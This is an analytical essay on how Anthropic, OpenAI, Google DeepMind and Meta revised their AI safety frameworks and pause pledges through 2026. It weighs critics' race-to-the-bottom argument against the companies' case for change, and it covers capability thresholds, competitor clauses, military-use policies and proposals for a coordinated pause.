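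Anthropic revised the policy three more times before the Index's evidence cutoff on 3 June. Version 3.1 added that the appendix does not stop Anthropic from pausing in other circumstances. In the current wording, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require it. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, which seems right, since a company can pause even if its own policy doesn't mention it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.

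Version 3.3 made the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons easier to meet in one way and harder in another. The threshold now includes weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, whereas version 3.0 covered only far more harmful ones. But the model must now be able to substitute for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic thinks there may be hundreds, whereas before it only had to give a capable team significant help. The Index's reviewers missed version 3.3 because they worked from an April text, but version 3.3 did not affect the pause.

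Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the day after the Index came out, and did not restore the pause either. Its most important change was to redefine "highly capable", the term on which both promises to delay depend. A model now counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and the trend points to further acceleration.

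Doubling the pace is a high threshold because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year. Anthropic also decided that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In principle, AI could do most AI research without triggering either promise.

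The other changes in version 3.4 are smaller. Anthropic now has to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, whereas before, all staff with regular clearance would see them. It also has to disclose each redaction it makes in the public version.

Anthropic clearly weakened its pledge as a whole, and it voided its promise to pause training until security was ready. Its own policy still requires it to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against biological and chemical misuse, publish its Risk Reports, and commission a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its procedures. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company wrote a separate and much thinner document to comply with California's SB 53.

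### OpenAI

OpenAI's change is older and smaller. Its 2023 framework barred it from releasing or further developing models whose risk scores stayed too high even with safeguards. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, still makes release and development depend on safeguards. OpenAI said when announcing it that models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards before release, and that models with "Critical" capability also need them during development.

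The main loosening is a new clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, subject to four conditions. It would have to:

- make sure that the danger from other developers' systems really has changed;
- tell the public that it is changing its requirements;
- judge that the change would add little to the total risk of severe harm;
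- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has made one. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because the event that triggers the clause also makes it easier to meet. Once a competitor's dangerous system is available, a second system with similar abilities adds less danger. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, but the competitor's could be very weak. OpenAI assesses all of this itself.

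The clause concerns safeguards and does not mention pausing. It weakens the pledge indirectly, because the company could release a model with weaker safeguards when it would otherwise have had to wait for the original ones.

OpenAI's clause is still considerably stricter than Anthropic's current appendix. OpenAI's requirements apply until a competitor has released something dangerous, and OpenAI must then announce any change. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has good evidence that its competitors are far behind or careful. OpenAI's clause is closer to the footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2, though the footnote was looser in one respect because a competitor only had to be on track to pass a threshold.

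OpenAI cut back some other commitments in version 2. In 2023 it had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. *Silent Revision* finds that version 2 has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation instead. Under a new footnote, versions made from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This includes fine-tuned versions, which have been trained further and could in principle have gained abilities the original lacked. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four risk areas in the 2023 framework.

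Version 2 also added "Research Categories", possible sources of severe harm that OpenAI wants to understand better before setting thresholds for them. It described in more detail what safeguards OpenAI expects to need and how it would show that they are sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking AI companies' safety work, found the new structure more sensible and thought the framework was much better on the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But he complained that OpenAI generally didn't specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework was not much of a commitment. That criticism may matter more than the clause on competitors, because OpenAI has little need for an exception if it decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

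OpenAI had not replaced version 2 of its framework when the Index appeared. On 28 May 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53, but said that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has one document for its voluntary commitments and another for the law.

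"Weakened" is a fair description of what OpenAI did, but "voided" is not. The clause on competitors was more than a year old when the Index came out and had been in force during the two previous editions, so new wording on this point can't explain OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C since December.

### Google DeepMind

One of the Index's reviewers considered Google DeepMind's pledge effectively voided. Sabina Nong told Krishan that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their pledges altogether, which is the best guide to what the reviewer meant. Google DeepMind's pledge is presumably the 2024 passage about pausing work, or adding protocols, if a model triggered an early warning before safeguards were ready.

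Deleting that passage would void it in the plain sense of the word, though the passage fell short of a firm promise to stop. The published comparisons also don't make clear when it was deleted. *Silent Revision* traces the changes from version 2.0 to 3.0 and from 3.0 to 3.1, but not the first revision, in February 2025, and it does not quote this deletion.

The changes it does quote show that Google DeepMind weakened the framework in other ways in September 2025. For example, the company changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, a model crossed this threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, for instance to twice the rate of 2020–2024. In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" to accelerate progress substantially from "historical rates".

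Without the number, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. *Silent Revision* points this out, but the change of verb may be more important. A threshold based on what a model can do gives advance warning, while one based on what people have already done with it can be crossed only after the acceleration has begun, when it may be too late for a pause to help much. Google DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

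Version 3.0 also added a provision, absent from version 2.0, that lets Google DeepMind consider "marginal risk" when deciding whether to deploy a model. Marginal risk is the danger the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This provision is the closest Google DeepMind's framework comes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses about competitors. It works against a pause in much the same way, because a dangerous model is easier to justify when more of them are already on the market.

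The same revision made it less clear who decides, because version 3.0 replaced the three councils named in version 2.0 with an "appropriate governance function". This helps explain the Index's criticism that outsiders can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release. Google DeepMind had also promised that its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through testing by people trying to break the model. After the revision, they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

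*Silent Revision* finds that Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in version 3.1 of its framework, in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute credits the updated framework with covering manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The institute still advised Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments", so it evidently did not think that version 3.1 had undone the earlier weakening.

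Google DeepMind must still test its models whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to a commitment Gallagher quotes. This leaves the company more room for judgment than its original aim of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute. Judging by the texts that *Silent Revision* quotes, "weakened" is accurate. "Voided" may well be accurate for the sentence about pausing work, but it makes the original pledge sound firmer than it was.

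### Meta

Meta's first framework sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk. Meta would stop development of critical-risk models, and the instruction for high-risk models was "Do not release". Version 2, which Meta renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, changed that instruction to "Deploy with mitigations".

Those headings make the change look bigger than it is. Version 1.1 followed "Do not release" with an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate, so Meta could presumably release a high-risk model eventually if the safeguards worked. Version 2 lets Meta deploy such a model only if it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta therefore accepts about the same level of risk at release. The main difference is that it now starts from a plan to deploy rather than from a refusal.

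Meta also added a requirement that if a model crosses the high threshold in tests run before safeguards are applied, Meta will not release it externally without "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack. *Silent Revision* recorded the whole change as a weakening, but only because its rules count any change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening. The new requirement could matter a great deal for models whose weights Meta publishes, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the safeguards away. Anthropic warned in version 2.2 of its own policy that a model might be unable to pass tests of this kind once its weights were public. If Meta applies the rule strictly, it may rarely be able to publish the weights of a high-risk model.

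In both versions, the rule for high-risk models covers only external release, so it does not stop Meta from building such a model or using it internally. The pledge to stop development applied to models at the critical level, and Nong's statement that Meta dropped its pause presumably refers to that pledge. *Silent Revision* quotes the change for high-risk models but quotes none for critical models, so the claim that Meta abandoned the pause completely depends on the Index.

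Meta had already changed version 1.1 in March 2025 without giving it a new number. The replacement file on its website no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones. It also changed the trigger for the rule against release from a "catastrophic outcome" to a "threat scenario".

Version 2 was much more open, with a changelog that plainly states the move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". *Silent Revision* counted 57 new commitments, far more than any of the other companies added in a single revision. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's provisions on loss of control to be among the industry's constructive attempts to deal with existential risk.

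Meta slightly weakened its rule for releasing high-risk models but added a great deal to the framework around it. The institute also seems to have seen differences between the four companies, since it asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pause commitments but gave OpenAI and Meta mainly other advice, such as setting measurable thresholds.

### Bans on military use

The Future of Life Institute's Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. They began to seek defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were already doing. The reviewers saw this as an emerging source of harm.

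A ban on military use restricts what customers may do with a finished model, whereas a pause pledge restricts what the developer may build or release. Anthropic, for example, sets limits on customers in a usage policy that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The military reversal shows that the same companies also changed their minds about a commitment unrelated to capability thresholds. It is not further evidence that the safety frameworks have weakened, because a company could drop one promise and keep the other.

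Anthropic kept restrictions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave up a Pentagon contract rather than agree to unrestricted use of its model. The reviewers still criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the US campaign against Iran. The institute advised Anthropic to set stronger safeguards for military use.

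Journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and added that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. By that reasoning, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons allows its model to help choose targets as long as a person gives the order. Amodei's answer suggests that Anthropic cannot always tell whether a military customer is keeping to its limits.

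## The case that this is a harmful retreat

In 2023, Anthropic hoped its policy would start a race to the top. The Future of Life Institute reports that the reviewers think the revised pledges instead encourage "a collective race to the bottom". The reviewers want the companies to treat the promise to pause as "a genuine and unilateral red line", whatever competitors do.

### A promise that costs nothing until it matters

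While its models are far from dangerous, a company loses nothing by promising to pause. The promise starts to matter only when a model nears the threshold for pausing, because the company would then have to stop work it would otherwise continue. If the company rewrites the promise at that point, the promise will have reassured the public for a few years without protecting anyone.

The timing fits this argument better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute describes the first half of 2026 as a turning point, when models reached abilities that the companies themselves thought too serious to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic removed its training pause that February, but OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, well before the turning point.

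Even before version 3.0, some critics thought the pledges were too easy to change. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the warning-sign tests for the next safety level before it trained an ASL-3 model, but a later version of the policy contained only general thresholds for that level. The post questions the value of a commitment that a company can go back on without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy at any time, and pointed to its defined process for making changes. That process requires board approval, which may slow changes, but it doesn't let regulators or the public block them.

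One commenter went further in a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. "That's not how commitments work," the commenter wrote, arguing that a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would change the policy.

This objection weakens the reviewers' case, because if the old pledge never really bound Anthropic, deleting it did less harm than they suggest. The pledge was probably partly binding, since a company that drops a published promise has to explain itself and risks bad publicity. Anthropic seems to have suffered little for dropping this one. It got some critical headlines but came first in the Index less than five months later.

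The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments but credited it for saying so. He thought breaking commitments officially showed more integrity than "silently breaking them later", especially just before a release. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone, governments and the public can at least see from the new text that they shouldn't count on a pause. The reviewers' argument is stronger if the old pledge would have changed what Anthropic did, which nobody outside the company can know.

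### How the least careful company could set the standard

The reviewers' second argument is about what happens when several companies have conditional pledges at once. The Future of Life Institute quotes them as finding the same weakness in "all the developers", which don't have to apply their rules strictly if competitors don't apply similar ones.

The race would start when the least careful company able to build a dangerous model releases one with poor safeguards. A second company may then relax its own safeguards, and a third can cite both as a reason to do the same. The industry's standards would fall even though each company followed its own framework and nobody decided to lower them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than such a competitor would slow the fall only a little.

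Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could also raise standards, but a single careless competitor would cancel it. If five competitors had highly capable models and each had an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be about 59% (0.9⁵). Anthropic would also need strong evidence that each one was careful.

The reviewers' generalisation is a bit too broad. Google DeepMind's provision on marginal risk and Meta's narrower scope both depend on what competitors have released, but neither expressly allows the company to relax its rules because a competitor's safeguards are poor. Sabina Nong also oversimplified Anthropic's position when she told Krishan that the company would only consider pausing if its competitors did the same, because Anthropic also promises to delay if it is well ahead of everyone else.

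The larger problem is that the revised texts show only that such a race is possible. To show that it has begun, the reviewers would need cases where a company lowered its safeguards because a competitor had poor ones, and the Index's published findings don't include any. Gallagher is more confident and concludes that a system of self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules". The incentives do favor that outcome, but the published frameworks still differ a lot. Meta, for example, added many new commitments in April 2026, when it could have settled for fewer.

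The companies' calls for a coordinated pause don't solve the problem of who goes first. The Future of Life Institute points out that they also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. In his statement for the Index, David Krueger called the chief executives' recent gestures towards a pause or slowdown "welcome", but complained that they still weren't telling people how urgent the risk is or how unprepared they are. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and thinks the companies themselves are becoming anxious about losing control. His statement doesn't mention the old pledges, so it supports the reviewers' sense of urgency more than their argument that conditional promises lower standards.

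### What a clear threshold was for

METR originally proposed these policies. Its policy director, Chris Painter, liked that Anthropic's revision emphasizes transparent risk reporting and safety roadmaps that outsiders can check, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. But he worried that the more flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises so gradually that nobody reacts.

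A capability threshold helps to prevent a company from gradually accepting more risk, because the company chooses the threshold before it has a finished model to sell. When the model arrives, the main question is whether it has crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), much more depends on whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, which it must explain in its regular Risk Reports. In each report, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that its latest model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. If it accepted 20% more risk each time, the risk would be about six times as high after ten reports.

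Judging a model's danger against that of competitors' models could make this worse, because each release raises the baseline for the next one. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out such comparisons.

Public reports are a partial remedy, since readers can compare the tenth report with the first and see how far the company has moved, so Painter's praise for them makes sense. But someone still has to notice the drift and persuade the company to stop, whereas the old threshold was meant to make stopping the default. A company can also move a threshold a little at a time, just as it can accept a little more risk each time. Anthropic replaced several of its own thresholds between 2023 and 2026.

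### The prediction that companies would drop these policies

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recalls. They reasoned that a company has to build models near the frontier to attract researchers and investment, and that only large technology companies and very large investors can afford to provide the computing power for this. Those backers want a return, and if they believed that a company might refuse to release a model for reasons of conscience, they could fund a less scrupulous competitor or build the model themselves. Hermle and Leicht concluded that even a company founded for safety has to behave much like one trying to maximise profit.

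Hermle and Leicht's main example was the OpenAI board's attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, nearly hired most of OpenAI's staff within days, and Altman returned. Hermle and Leicht expected safety policies to do no better than the board, because no outside body could make a company keep its policy or follow it.

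About 19 months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, so the prediction was largely right about the policy's most demanding part. "Discarded" is too strong for the policy as a whole, which Anthropic revised and in some respects extended. Gallagher sees support for the prediction in Karnofsky's statement that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of this pressure. His account shows that the policy had become inconvenient, but not that investors demanded the change. Fear of falling behind competitors could have had the same effect without pressure from investors.

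There is also some evidence against the economic explanation. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it endorsed SB 53. One can explain both as good for its reputation and therefore its profits, but an explanation that fits every choice a company makes is hard to test. Hermle and Leicht also noted that Meta had published no such policy and hadn't obviously suffered for it. Meta later published one anyway, though Hermle and Leicht had argued that even a purely profit-seeking company might do so to reduce the pressure for regulation.

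Hermle and Leicht's argument is more useful for predicting what happens to costly promises than for fully explaining why companies behave as they do. They thought the public and politicians should pay much less attention to these policies, because the policies could create a false sense of security and weaken the case for laws. The Index's reviewers also want outside checks, but they want the companies to restore the promise to pause as well.

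### Did Anthropic's retreat cause the others?

One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". If this means that the other companies weakened their pledges because Anthropic did, the dates mostly contradict it. Meta narrowed its first framework in March 2025, OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April, and Google DeepMind introduced marginal risk in September, all before Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic's older footnote was a precedent, but so was METR's 2023 proposal, so OpenAI need not have copied Anthropic.

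If any company imitated Anthropic, it was most likely Meta, which revised its framework in April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic published version 3.0. But Meta presumably began work on such a large revision before version 3.0 came out, and the Index gives no evidence, such as a statement from Meta, that one led to the other. Google DeepMind also revised its framework that April, but mostly strengthened it.

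The race to the bottom doesn't depend on companies copying Anthropic, since several companies under the same competitive pressure could weaken their pledges independently. The claim that one company's retreat gives the others an excuse does need evidence of influence, and so far it is mainly a warning. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund feared that other developers would use Anthropic's update as an excuse to loosen their own policies. Their fear is reasonable because Anthropic had the strongest reputation for safety and a competitor can now ask why it should promise more, but it doesn't show that Anthropic influenced companies that had already weakened their pledges.

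The reviewer may also have meant that Anthropic damaged the credibility of all such pledges, whatever the other companies wrote. That claim is easier to defend, because if the company that did most to promote the promise to pause wouldn't keep it, governments have less reason to trust similar promises from anyone else.

Companies also copy each other's stricter commitments. In September 2026, OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on independent auditors, according to IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026). Opening a company to auditors is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on its next model, so this doesn't show that companies would match each other's pauses. OpenAI's pledge does count against Nong's prediction to Krishan that companies will "take back their promises more and more", at least if she meant all their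 promises.

### Do the companies plan to release unsafe systems?

The most serious accusation comes from Stuart Russell. In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, he says companies have backed away from matching safety measures to capabilities and now plan to release systems even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe".

The revised texts don't support this as a general claim. Meta and OpenAI still require safeguards before they release a high-risk model, and Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections. None of them has announced plans to release a model it knows is unsafe.

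Russell's claim is closer to the truth if "unsafe" refers to the danger of the model itself rather than the danger it adds to that of models already on the market. A model that could help someone cause a catastrophe is still dangerous if a competitor sells a similar one, but the provisions on competitors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could make such a model easier to release. These provisions therefore leave the companies free to take risks that their earlier policies would have treated as unacceptable, and Russell treats that freedom as a plan to take them.

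The companies' conduct is mixed evidence. The Future of Life Institute says that in June 2026 Anthropic gave the public only Fable 5, a "safeguarded successor" to its Mythos system, even though its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. But within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. Anthropic evidently thought its safeguards were good enough for release and the government didn't, which suggests the companies and their critics may often disagree about what is "demonstrably unsafe".

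In July, Altman confirmed that OpenAI had deactivated a model after a security breach involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Nolan reported in *Has OpenAI already quietly hit pause on some AI development?* (2026). This is some evidence that OpenAI will withdraw a model when something goes wrong. But the old pledges were supposed to make companies stop earlier, when tests showed warning signs and before anything went wrong.

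### What stopping alone would achieve

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, has doubts about companies stopping alone. He told Krishan that the companies had promoted their pledges on the basis that "a promise is a promise". But he also said that people inside them "feel really trapped in this race", and that if a company stopped, competitors would take its business. He proposes binding safety standards for everyone.

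That is in tension with the demand for a unilateral pause, but the two can be reconciled. A company that has promised to stop alone has a strong reason to lobby for a law that would make its competitors stop too. A company that can continue whenever its competitors do has less need for the law. A firm pledge could therefore be valuable even if the company never had to pause, provided it used its influence to get such a law passed. If the law didn't pass, the company would have to choose between falling behind its competitors and breaking its pledge. In their published comments, the reviewers don't explain what the public would gain if the most careful company stopped and the others continued.

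## The case that the old pledges had to change

Anthropic argues that the public could end up worse off if the most careful company paused development while the others continued. In version 3.0 of its policy, it attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Earlier versions aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did, but the public faces the combined risk from every developer's models. A company that paused alone might hardly reduce that risk. Anthropic argues that such a company would also lose its ability to do safety research, presumably because the most useful research needs the most advanced models.

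Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. Some critics partly agree. Gallagher, who wants outsiders to write the industry's safety standards, concludes that Anthropic's old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

The argument holds only if the company that keeps going is more careful than the rivals it would otherwise fall behind. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic has better grounds than most for believing it, since it ranked first in the Index, but its grade was a C+. It also gave up the pledge because of a forecast, acknowledging that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

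In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that when the leader in a race offers a draw, the others have reason to take it seriously because the leader is giving up a likely win. A company that has already dropped out has less to offer. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone in the political climate of early 2026, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, which he describes in a private document. But those circumstances depend on things like the political mood and who would find the evidence convincing, and he doubts he could turn them into a reliable rule in advance.

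The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also point to competition. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in Davos in January 2026 that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination", according to a World Economic Forum transcript. None of them was defending a particular edit. Their reasoning could justify OpenAI's clause about competitors and Google DeepMind's provision on marginal risk, but it doesn't explain why Google DeepMind removed the number from its threshold for AI research or stopped naming the councils that make decisions.

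### Thresholds that were hard to measure

The people who designed these policies in 2023 expected a dangerous model to be fairly easy to recognise. When a model crossed a threshold, the company would add safeguards and show its evidence to governments and competitors, who might then act too. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic says this mostly didn't happen, because its models reached a "zone of ambiguity" where the company could not tell whether they had crossed the threshold.

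Biological weapons are the main example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a model can answer questions about pathogens well without being much help to a novice in a laboratory, so the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Karnofsky reports that nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they guard against was high.

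This makes a pause harder to justify than the designers expected. A company may become unable to prove that its model is safe long before it can prove that the model is dangerous. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to spend a long time in this "grey zone". If it paused there, it would suffer all the disadvantages of stopping, and governments would probably think it was raising a false alarm. He helped METR develop the original idea, and he now thinks METR overestimated in its 2023 text how much tests would reveal and how willing politicians would be to treat AI as dangerous until it was proven safe.

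The difficulty of measurement is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the pause. A precautionary rule is most useful when a company is uncertain, as Anthropic was when it launched Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. But precaution may be more expensive at higher levels. Anthropic says it could put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs" and that this may not be true of the levels above it.

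### A rule that Anthropic did not expect to keep

The old policy left most of the safeguards for much more dangerous models undefined, but it called for security against attacks by states once a model could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building such a model within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

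Anthropic supports this with a RAND report. The report describes SL5, its highest security level, as "currently not possible" and says reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The quotation makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was, because the old policy's minimum was closer to SL4, one level lower. Even so, few people would expect a company to build defences against foreign intelligence services in two years without slowing down.

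Karnofsky thinks the requirement was doing harm before any model triggered it. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline was far away. The people assessing risk also knew that an alarming conclusion could badly damage the company while, in his view, doing the public little good. He felt pressure to conclude both that the models lacked dangerous abilities and that the safeguards were on track. Anthropic could have relieved this pressure by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It says it decided against that because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

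He contrasts this with Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to make its models hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. This meant adding filters to its products, handling complaints when the filters blocked harmless requests, deciding which customers to exempt, and getting other companies that sell access to its models to run the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the models would not have become as robust without something like the policy, because it made robustness a public goal that the leadership backed.

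He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner in a 5K gets a better time by aiming for a personal best than for the world record. He is less sure that the achievable targets were the right ones. The policy led staff to concentrate on a few measures to protect model weights, including limits on how quickly data could leave Anthropic's systems, and he worries that more ordinary security suffered.

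The pressure Karnofsky describes is probably the best evidence for changing the policy, because a company that is penalized for reporting danger has a reason not to find any. But it also counts against critics who think the old policy never bound Anthropic, since an empty promise would not have put anyone under pressure. Anthropic can now report an alarming result more honestly, but it no longer has to stop when it does. It could instead have kept the requirement to stop and let someone outside the company judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky considers outside review promising but still experimental, partly because suitable reviewers without ties to Anthropic are hard to find.

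### Whether it was more honest to revise early

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and he wishes it had come sooner. He thought that if Anthropic waited until the rule was about to stop a model, the change would look much more like the start of a race to the bottom. The company could also have kept the old policy and invoked its exception for reckless competitors when the time came. Some people hoped that invoking the exception would cause public alarm. Karnofsky expected that nobody would react and that other developers would learn they could drop such commitments without consequence.

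He also considered that regulators might conclude from the revision that companies' statements about what would make AI safe can't be relied on, or that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true, and he would rather let regulators draw them than accept the old policy's drawbacks to prevent that.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, several readers objected that Anthropic had not been so candid before. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses with the sirens. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies, that his own earlier writing had discussed escape clauses, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had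 promised what to whom. He accepts in the post that people easily got the wrong impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. So Anthropic may have been right to change the policy and still have misled people who relied on it.

Other commenters complained that few people had mentioned the money that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei stand to gain from Anthropic's success. Their financial interest is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A more direct reply was that Anthropic shouldn't treat the lack of political will as fixed, because Amodei could help create that will by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable.

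Karnofsky defended the revision partly by saying that he did not expect any leading AI company to unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this, so he saw little harm in admitting it. Six months later, OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its development, the first time it had done so over safety concerns. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that an internal policy document had committed the company to pausing model development once a model reached a certain threshold.

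The pause was short and covered only part of the company's work, so Karnofsky could reasonably say that it wasn't significant. But it shows that a written commitment can stop a company while its competitors are free to continue. The case for revision is therefore much stronger against pledges that could require a pause of years than against those that might require one of weeks.

### The calls for a coordinated pause

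The leaders of all three companies have said they would support slowing down together. When asked in another session at Davos whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, Hassabis said "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* set out the most detailed conditions for a pause. It says that AI systems already write most of the company's code and might eventually design their own successors. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that safety research and society can keep up. A meaningful pause, it says, would need several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. If such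 verification were possible and the others stopped too, Anthropic "expect[s]" that it would slow down or pause, which is weaker than promising to do so.

On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow frontier development "when needed". They don't say that OpenAI would stop, or on what conditions. In the same essay, they list building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and expect that AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argue that researchers need such systems to make fast progress on safety, but a pause would presumably have to restrict this kind of work.

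In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause (Fortune, 2026). Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed it. By September, Pachocki was writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI has since said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop, even if its models then improve more slowly.

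The Future of Life Institute was not impressed by the companies' calls for restraint before its Index. It says they made them "at least rhetorically" and points out that none of the companies has committed to move first. It also attributes much the same strict conditions to all three, which is a little unfair because most of them are Anthropic's. Hassabis asked for more, wanting every company and country to join, and Altman and Pachocki were vaguer.

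The institute mainly objects that the pause has no defined trigger, end point or judge of compliance. Each gap would let a company support a pause in principle without ever taking part in one. Without an agreed trigger, a company can always say that the time hasn't come. If nobody knows what would end the pause, it can't tell how much it is agreeing to give up. And without a judge, each developer decides for itself whether the others have complied.

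Anthropic doesn't dispute this. It wrote in its essay that a credible pause has to specify all three, and it promised to organise discussions and research on how a pause could work. Yet its 2023 policy had already specified them for Anthropic itself: a capability threshold, adequate safeguards and the company's own leaders. Those answers had serious flaws, especially the last, but the joint proposals don't yet include anything as definite.

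### When a pledge to stop alone would work

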